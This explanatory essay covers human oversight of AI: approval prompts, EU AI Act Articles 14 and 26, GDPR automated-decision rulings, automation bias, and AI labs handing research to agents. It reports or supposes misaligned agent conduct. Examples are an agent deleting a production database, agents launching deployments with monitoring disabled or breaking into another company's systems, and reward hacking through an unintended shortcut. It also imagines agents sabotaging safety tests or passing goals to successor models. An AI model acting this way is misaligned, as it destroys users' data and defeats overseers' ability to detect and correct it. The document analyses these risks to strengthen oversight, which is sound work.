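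Engineers who use auto mode combine it with manual approval, according to the customers that Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou left an agent running from ten at night until five in the morning and found three sets of code changes to review, but he returns to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto approves each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Both reserve manual approval for the actions that are hardest to undo. However, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce.

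Fixed limits on the files and networks an agent can reach provide protection that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes the company's case for using such limits instead of relying only on prompts and the model's own judgement. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that better models and safeguards keep making failures less likely, but the damage a single failure could do grows as agents gain access to more. A check that misses one dangerous command in ten is a large improvement when the command can delete a test folder, but much less reassuring when it can delete all of a company's data.

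Crane reached a similar conclusion. He wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that the agent can't give itself, such as one sent to someone's phone. He also wants tokens limited to a particular operation, backups stored apart from the data, and published commitments on how quickly a hosting company will restore lost data. He argues that instructions to the model can't be the only protection. A confirmation by phone is still a permission prompt, but a person is more likely to read one that appears twice a year than one that appears a hundred times a day. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. Abdelwahab writes that users can now undo these deletions instantly, so an owner who starts getting texts about a missing database, as Crane did, has two days to restore it.

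## The EU's legal duty of human oversight

Anthropic could stop asking its users to approve commands because no law required a person to approve them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will soon require companies to make human oversight possible for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems help make sensitive decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a benefit. Others are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. A coding agent working on a car rental database fits neither description, so the duty would almost certainly not have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's data.

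### What Article 14 requires

The duty is in Article 14 of the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its wording as of July 2026. Suppose a supermarket chain buys an AI system that ranks job applicants and asks a recruiter to oversee it. The system has to reach the chain in a form that enables the recruiter, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions
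- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, by means that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't require the recruiter to approve each ranking, so watching a feed of results with a stop button at hand might be enough.

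The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are the uses in which a false match could lead to an arrest. Two reviewers can also miss most errors. If each caught 13.6 per cent, as the testers did in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, they would together catch about 25 per cent, assuming their misses were independent, and fewer if they overlooked the same things.

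The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. As the deployer, the supermarket chain must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system.

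Neither company necessarily knows enough to judge whether the oversight will work. The provider may know how often the ranking goes wrong, but not that the recruiter has to check 200 applications in an eight-hour day, or less than two and a half minutes for each. The chain knows about this workload but may not know the error rate. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so the chain can assign a well-designed override button to a recruiter who has no time to use it.

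### Postponed to December 2027

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that help to make decisions about people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed the start to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025. For AI in regulated products, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two new dates for deployers.

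The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. Without standards, a provider has to guess what an inspector would accept as effective oversight. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has published advice in its *Human oversight guideline*, which refers to the 2024 version of the law.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a ranking system before the start date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The supermarket chain could therefore buy a system in 2029 that has none of the oversight features. The Commission can also limit the requirements for products covered by their own safety laws, if those laws protect people at least as well.

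The regulation also softened a general duty to teach staff about AI. Companies must now support their staff's understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The requirement that overseers be competent and trained remains.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older rule that already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

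In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's top court, made it much harder for a company to avoid the article by adding one person at the end of the process and saying that the decision was no longer "solely" automated. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret the article.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that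 its clients made the actual decisions.

If the court had accepted that argument, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have had no duty to, because the lender had officially made the decision. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same thing can happen in any chain of automated layers when the last layer is legally responsible but only an earlier one has the information.

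The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that in those circumstances the score is itself an automated decision, even though a bank formally decides afterwards. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. The ruling didn't ban credit scoring. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception.

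The test is whether the score plays a "determining role", which depends on how much the person making the final decision relies on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking system does more than advise if a recruiter signs every rejection it suggests. The court gave no threshold, so it is unclear whether the ranking would fall outside Article 22 if the recruiter departed from it in one case out of ten. An employer could be tempted to arrange just enough disagreement to try to avoid the article.

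The Commission has since proposed weakening Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped the proposal.

### How closely people follow a machine

Both laws depend on whether a person will reject an automated recommendation when it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reviewed the evidence on this in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

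In the largest experiment it describes, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not, and others received none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, so how fairly applicants were treated depended heavily on which system the employer had installed. Participants also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, so training them to recognise bias might not have been enough.

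Expertise doesn't prevent automation bias either. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced their accuracy, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes, and they chose significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation. Other research cited by the EDPS found that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, so a requirement to explain outputs could help or harm oversight depending on how providers meet it.

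Two experiments from 2026 point the same way: Anthropic's planted-command test and the study of analysts who mostly adopted their agent's choices.

Figures from real use are harder to interpret. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. As with the approval rate for permission prompts, no one can tell from this figure whether the officers were careless without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

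The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight:

| About | Mistaken assumptions |
|---|---|
| The system | It will meet only the conditions its designers expected. It will hand over to a person in unusual cases. |
| The person and the system together | Automation doesn't affect human judgement. A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. The supervisor has the authority to decide. People and machines work better in combination. The supervisor has adequate means to override the system. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight makes up for a system's faults. |
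| The person | The supervisor knows what to do, is able to do it and has the right intentions. |

Several of these failed at once in Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Article 14 would have required a system that advisers could override. The deployer is responsible for stopping managers from forbidding overrides, because it must give overseers authority and support.

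### Does a weak duty do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has argued that duties of human oversight can make matters worse, because overseers who can't do what the law expects of them legitimise systems that an organisation should not be using at all. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism of Article 14, saying there is no evidence that such oversight works.

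The EDPS shares part of this concern and warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect a person to catch its errors. The overseer can also take the blame for other people's design faults. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

"No evidence" is too strong. Most of these experiments measure how much worse people do when the advice is wrong, which shows that they are unreliable reviewers, but not that they add nothing compared with having no reviewer. Article 14 also aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and robustness, so the Act doesn't treat oversight as a substitute for a good system.

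The better reply to Green is that a weak reviewer can still be useful against a repeated mistake. Suppose the supermarket's system wrongly rejects everyone whose CV lists only part-time work, and the recruiter notices just 5 per cent of these rejections. The chance of missing all of the first 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 per cent. If noticing one is enough to suspend the system, the recruiter will probably stop it before it harms many more people, but if the recruiter can only correct that one application, 95 per cent of the wrongly rejected applicants will stay rejected.

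This makes the power to stop a system more important than the quality of each review. Robodebt's compliance officers noticed wrong debts early but had no power to halt the program. Under Article 26, an employer that learns of such a pattern must suspend the system and report the risk, rather than just correct one file. An investigator can then use the logs to look for other victims. The argument fails if the recruiter can't recognise the error, for instance because a CV looks weak to the recruiter for the same reason the system rejected it. It also fails for a single disastrous action, where there is no second case to notice.

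The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority did not reject her complaint until June 2020. A deployer that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the relevant records more than a year before that decision.

To catch individual errors, overseers need more than the power to stop the system. The EDPS asks that they have enough time, relevant expertise, training that includes examples of the system failing, and protection when they override it. Where nobody can review every decision, staff can review a sample, with more checks on risky or uncertain cases. But sampling usually finds errors after they have taken effect, and people outside the sample may never learn that the system treated them wrongly.

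The largest gap in the law is that a provider and an employer can satisfy the wording of Articles 14 and 26 without finding out how many errors the overseer catches. Security screening shows that measuring this is practical. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives the screener immediate feedback on whether they spotted or missed one, so it serves as both a seeded-flaw test and practice. An employer could do the same with applications that it knows the system has ranked wrongly. The EDPS also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations should justify using an automated system at all and publish the results of testing their human oversight. This would answer much of Green's objection, because an organisation whose overseers caught almost nothing would have to publish that result.

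### Agents that take thousands of steps

Article 14 suits a system that produces one score or ranking at a time, but it is harder to apply to an agent. Suppose the supermarket chain asks an agent to "find five good candidates for warehouse manager". The agent takes 5,000 steps to write its own selection criteria, read 400 CVs, look up former employers, reject 395 people and draft the emails. At 30 seconds a step, the recruiter would need about 42 hours to review them all, so the chain has to choose which steps a person will see.

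Much of the expert guidance published in 2026 bases the need for a human decision on how risky an action is and whether it can be reversed. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and wherever the user has set a limit. An organisation can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable. If 2 per cent of the hiring agent's steps need approval, the recruiter has 100 decisions to make, which take 50 minutes. This approach would also have required approval for the PocketOS deletion, if some component had identified it as irreversible.

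In the hiring example, the agent may have settled most of the rejections at step 40, when it wrote "no gaps in employment" in its list of criteria. That step looks harmless, and anyone could reverse it by deleting a line, whereas sending the rejections is plainly irreversible. A recruiter who approves the emails at the end is like the bank that received SCHUFA's score. The recruiter formally decides, but an earlier step, which the recruiter may not know about, has already determined the outcome.

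In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research organisation Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish three stages at which a person can influence an agent's work: steering it before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing it afterwards. They argue that people can intervene effectively at each stage only if they know enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and can control it. They found that the builders of the agents they observed tend to supply pause buttons and approval prompts, which are easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done.

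Their main evidence comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own work. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automated check, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. None of the agent's steps was irreversible or obviously risky, so approval prompts based on risk would probably have missed the shortcut.

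But auditing takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record came to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it.

For monitoring, they recommend showing a few signs that the work is going wrong instead of a running log. A scientist at the laboratory used a simple graph of the movements of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines rose and fell together, something earlier in the analysis had to be wrong. But the graph could still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when moving data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

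Steering comes closest to the original problem of a vague instruction. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much of the method to put in their prompts. A short prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions, while writing a detailed one meant doing part of the agent's scientific work. For the supermarket chain, steering would mean having the recruiter write or approve the selection criteria before the agent reads any CVs. This single decision, expressed in ordinary language, would affect all 400 applicants.

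Passi and Singh studied how oversight works in practice and didn't measure how many errors their recommendations would catch. Their approach also depends on someone having time to audit, and an audit can't prevent a database deletion that has already happened. Approval based on risk and reversibility is better at preventing sudden, irreversible damage, while steering and auditing are better at finding a bad criterion or a wrong method. An agent that makes decisions about people needs both kinds of oversight, and the recruiter should approve the criteria as well as the emails.

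Article 14 allows any of these arrangements, because it requires only that oversight match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The technical standards, whose delay postponed the duty, will largely determine how many of the hiring agent's 5,000 steps a person has to see.

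## AI companies handing their research to agents

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, whereas the supermarket chain's recruiter had one to oversee. Part of the Anthropic agents' work goes into the company's next models, which will power later agents.

A researcher might ask an agent to "find out whether this new data makes the model better at long tasks" without saying what counts as better, how many experiments are enough or which side effects would matter. An agent that settles on one benchmark score has chosen a proxy for improvement. If that score determines which data goes into the next model, the agent's choice affects everyone who uses that model.

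Apollo Research's report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that AI companies are handing to agents: doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. The handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors and no person takes part in any of the three. Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect this between 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this point has not been reached and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

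### Doing the work

The companies publish different figures on how much of the work agents do. Several of the figures below come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 30,000 | Agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, August 2026 |
| More than 90% | Share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote, November 2026 |
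| More than 90% | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development in which AI at least "collaborates" |
| 26% | Share of the same work that AI "leads", August 2026 (under 1% in February) |
| 5.7 | Days of agent work for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, November 2026 |

The terms "collaborates" and "leads" come from Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. When AI collaborates, it does large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and join the pieces together. When it leads, a person makes a high-level request and the agent does most of the task from start to finish, while the person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

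The 26 per cent is the most informative of these figures. Cheaper agents can increase both the number of agents and the amount of code without improving the research. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months means people have stopped directing a large part of the work step by step. An agent that works from a high-level request has to fill more gaps, and someone can approve the output without understanding how the agent produced it.

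An average can also hide which research the agents lead. Suppose a company has four lines of research with 25 tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those 26 tasks might be spread across all four lines, with people doing most of the work in each. Or they might be all 25 tasks in one line and one task elsewhere, in which case that line already runs almost by itself. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each kind of task and to identify any line in which AI leads every task.

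### Reviewing the work

At Anthropic, models called monitors read transcripts of what agents did and flag about 100,000 a week as possibly harmful. Other models filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read roughly 50.

People read one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, from which Pistillo and colleagues estimate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. On that estimate, people read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's own reporting implies that people reviewed between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of its internal coding agents. The two companies don't count exactly the same thing, so the difference in review rates may mean little.

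Fifty transcripts could be enough if most flags are false alarms and the filter reliably puts the worst cases first. If it doesn't, people will see almost none of the serious cases. For example, if 100 of the 100,000 flags were serious, fifty flags chosen at random each week would include a serious one about once every 20 weeks. Whether people see the serious cases therefore depends almost entirely on the filtering, and Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that it had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps.

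The figure of 50 transcripts covers only dedicated safety review, so it leaves out engineers who read an agent's code before using it. That kind of reading seems to be declining too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of new code has grown while the number of human review comments per line has fallen. Better code could explain the drop in comments, but a drop would also be expected if reviewers couldn't keep up.

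In some projects, nobody needs to read the agents' record because a machine can check the result. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. A machine verified the result, but most AI research has no such check. For example, no program can confirm that a new training method has made a model more honest.

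Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. OpenAI monitors most but not all settings, and has disclosed that some of its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Companies may also fail to act on warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI failed to act on signs of trouble for weeks before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026.

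### Deciding what to do

Companies have handed agents much less of the decision-making. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into setting direction (choosing the questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving costly or hard-to-reverse steps, such as a large training run or a model release). People still set the broad direction, and senior staff still approve releases.

In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the company reported that a person's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction. Anthropic has also told investors that it is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it hasn't said which ones.

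A person who sets the direction may still control less of the research than it seems. Suppose a research director asks for "the most promising way to make training cheaper", and agents test forty ideas and present three. The director chooses one of the three, but the agents have already rejected the other thirty-seven. They may have rejected an idea that would have made the next model easier to monitor, because the director never said that this mattered.

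### Why the human steps look expensive

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts dominate. If people's steps originally take a share *h* of the time, and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. If people's steps take 20 per cent of the time, automating everything else can make the process at most five times as fast.

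Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people's steps take 20, including a five-day safety review.

| Speed of the automated part | Automated part | People's steps | Whole project | Safety review's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80 days | 20 days | 100 days | 5% |
| 4× | 20 days | 20 days | 40 days | 12.5% |
| 16× | 5 days | 20 days | 25 days | 20% |
| 80× | 1 day | 20 days | 21 days | 24% |
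| No limit | 0 days | 20 days | 20 days | 25% |

In every row, the review takes five days and finds the same number of problems. But dropping it shortens the project by 5 per cent in the first row and by 25 per cent in the last. If the company drops it in the last row, 15 days of human steps remain, and the next five-day step accounts for a third of the project. Each removal strengthens the case for removing the next step, even though that step has not changed.

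Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic expects that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead, so a company may worry that keeping its five-day review will put it behind competitors for much longer than five days.

The law describes a research company imperfectly. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, so removing the waits could make a single session up to five times as fast. But a researcher who runs ten sessions at once can work on one while the others wait, so the waits slow the company much less. A review also adds no delay if it runs alongside something slower. If an experiment occupies thousands of chips for a week, someone can spend three days of that week reading the plan for the next experiment without delaying either.

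Nobody knows how much of AI research is limited by computing power rather than labour. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that making the labour about five times as fast would roughly double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress this way would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than it was observing, but Redwood Research doubts that estimate. If Anthropic is closer to right, removing people gains less than the table suggests, and the commercial case for keeping them is stronger.

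### From one model to the next

In most of the earlier cases, a bad guess damaged one piece of work, but when agents build models, a flaw in an agent could end up in its successor.

This could happen without bad intent. Suppose a company asks its agents to make the next model "more honest". A current model grades thousands of practice answers, and training makes the new model more likely to answer in the ways that scored well. If the grader scores confident answers slightly higher than ones that admit a gap, the new model will admit slightly fewer gaps than the old one. The new model then grades its successor's answers. The company's honesty score stays high throughout, because each model does well by the standard it was trained to meet.

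Pistillo and colleagues are more worried about a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such an agent might influence its successor's training data or rewards to pass on its goals, or sabotage the tests that would reveal the misalignment. They call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the flaw and is more capable than the last.

There is evidence for some parts of this account. AI companies already use models to generate and filter training data, to supply rewards in training and to summarise the results of safety tests. Training can accidentally reward bad behaviour. According to Axios, OpenAI found that agents in one of its training runs had earned rewards for using unintended methods. Tests can also fail to detect a misaligned model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", to be misaligned, and standard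 alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's production models.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that this cycle could occur, but they cite no case of a model deliberately passing its goals to a successor or of a flaw growing over several generations. They label their diagram of the cycle "illustrative". They write that there is a "significant chance" of a company handing its research to a misaligned agent, but give no number.

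A flaw is much less likely to survive several generations of models if each generation is tested independently. Suppose each generation's tests catch the flaw 80 per cent of the time. If the tests for four successive models are independent, the chance that the flaw gets past all of them is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. If all four sets of tests miss the flaw in the same cases, as correlated errors between models would suggest, the chance stays at one in five. A flawed model that helps write the tests could raise it further. Even if a company can't prove that any model is aligned, it can reduce this risk, for example by having people or outside evaluators design some of the tests and keeping those tests away from the agents.

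### Measuring whether people catch anything

AI companies have started to test their monitors. Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's automated reviewer and Anthropic's auto mode. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who read what the monitors send them, and OpenAI lists standards for its human reviewers as future work.

A proposed seeded-flaw test of the whole chain would measure the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, that gets past both the monitors and the people. American regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

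At Anthropic's scale, a test of the whole chain would provide little information about how well the people in it catch flaws. Suppose the company planted 1,000 flaws and the monitors flagged 900. If the filter treated these like any other flags, people would read fewer than one of them on average. A bad result would be useful, but it would mostly measure the filter. To test the readers, the company would have to put flaws directly into the batch they read. Ten a week would give 100 results in ten weeks and take up a fifth of their reading time.

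The planted flaws would have to be subtle, since reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual and make the system look better than it is. The company would also have to be able to remove every flaw afterwards, because any left in place could end up in a real model.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to measure the time from a flawed action to its fix in three parts: how long a monitor takes to flag the action, how long a person takes to look at the flag, and how long that person then takes to stop the problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the action within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

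A sudden rise in flags could make these delays much longer. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people needed to read, reading them at 50 a week would take almost two years. People would speed up in an emergency, but no one has shown that they could speed up enough. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a lengthening delay as a warning.

The delay is also only a proxy, because a company could shorten it by closing flags carelessly or letting agents close them. Pistillo and colleagues want flags resolved by agents to be reported separately. The two measurements are more useful together, because a team that closes flags without reading them will have a short delay but miss the planted flaws.

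### Decisions no agent may take

Another proposal would have each company publish a list of decisions that it will never leave to agents, however capable they become. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the list might include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, shutting down agents and weakening the monitoring. The company would also report every time an agent made such a decision anyway.

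The list is less likely to cause approval fatigue than approving actions one at a time, because a company might make only a few dozen of these decisions a year. But having few decisions to make doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The analysts in the experiment on research choices also had few, and they still mostly sided with the agent. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the responsible people reject. With so few real decisions, the company would have to collect results for a long time or use practice cases, which people may take less seriously.

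A list also works best for decisions that everyone recognises as decisions. An agent trying to make the monitors cheaper to run might weaken them by shortening the text they read. The agent would call this an efficiency improvement, and nobody would send it to a safety committee. Someone therefore has to define the entry "weaken the monitoring" by its effect, for instance as any change after which the monitors catch fewer planted flaws.

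Limiting agents' resources avoids some of these problems. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much computing power agents can use for experiments the agents choose themselves, and whether they have access to training runs and safety tests. An agent with little computing power and no access to the tests can do little to affect its successor, even if it has persuaded its supervisor that it should.

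### Explaining the work without AI

Seeded-flaw tests measure whether people notice errors. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people understand what they are building. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team would not be allowed to use AI during the questioning.

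The auditors choose what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method. A contribution may come from hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the runs and accepted the results has to answer for it. Someone on the team must understand each key aspect, though no one person needs to know everything. Together, the team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was done, and be familiar with the main findings.

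If the team fails, it would have to stop developing that contribution, and any release that depends on it would have to wait until the team fixes the problem. A unit with repeated failures would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme in which an AI company has to show that its staff understand the work before continuing it.

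Some evidence suggests that such audits are needed. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library understood it less well than those who did not. They were also worse at reading and debugging code, and on average saved no significant amount of time. Expecting an audit might also make people more careful, since an older experiment found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

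A team could understand the agents' explanation well enough to pass an audit and still repeat any mistake in it. The auditors also don't expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody can yet do this reliably. That is fair to the team, but a flaw passed from one model to the next could well be hidden in what goes unexplained. The audits would be better at catching misunderstood requests and careless experiments than at catching a model that was hiding its goals.

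Audits are also slow human steps, which by Amdahl's law limit how much automation can speed up research, so a company is unlikely to keep them for long if its competitors don't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" on model capability, which each company would promise not to cross until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote for Anthropic that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, and offered to work on shared measures. The proposal would partly measure capability by how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This measure leaves out everything the model learns later through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill as an agent. The milestone would also need a measure, and a reasonable one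 would be the share of planted flaws that people catch.

### What outsiders found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest published look by outsiders at how far agents have taken over research inside an AI company. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

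METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The estimate may not apply to vaguer tasks, which are harder to grade.

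The assessment gives some support to the view that people are still in charge. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR believed AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon, and METR found no shortage of data or computing power that would hold progress back.

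METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic defines a related threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. It told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, says she thinks Anthropic has already met it.

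METR's work shows that outside reviewers can find problems in a company's risk reporting. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, which readers of that report could not have known. An earlier review by METR (2026) originally found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams.

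The check also had serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through. METR published its view of the July models in November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, which is quick for an outside review but still slow when the company may be moving twice as fast as it used to.

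### Deferring to a trustworthy model

All of these proposals assume that people should stay in the process. The opposing argument, which goes further than Green's objection to weak oversight, is that letting a model decide would be safer than keeping an exhausted reviewer if the model is more careful than the reviewer and has the same goal. Josh Clymer's 2025 essay for Redwood Research, *How Might We Safely Pass the Buck to AI?*, addresses how to make such a handover safe.

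This argument is strong for routine review. Anthropic's auto mode caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. People could not read 100 million transcripts a week, and requiring them to would only produce more careless approvals.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model is trustworthy. A tired person misses errors more or less at random, but a misaligned model might judge 9,990 of 10,000 cases correctly and deliberately get the other ten wrong, all of them about monitoring or about its successor. Its 99.9 per cent accuracy would look far better than the person's record, and testing it on ordinary cases would make it look better still. Hacker-Opus passed for a normal model in standard tests, so a company can't yet confirm that a model deserves this much trust.

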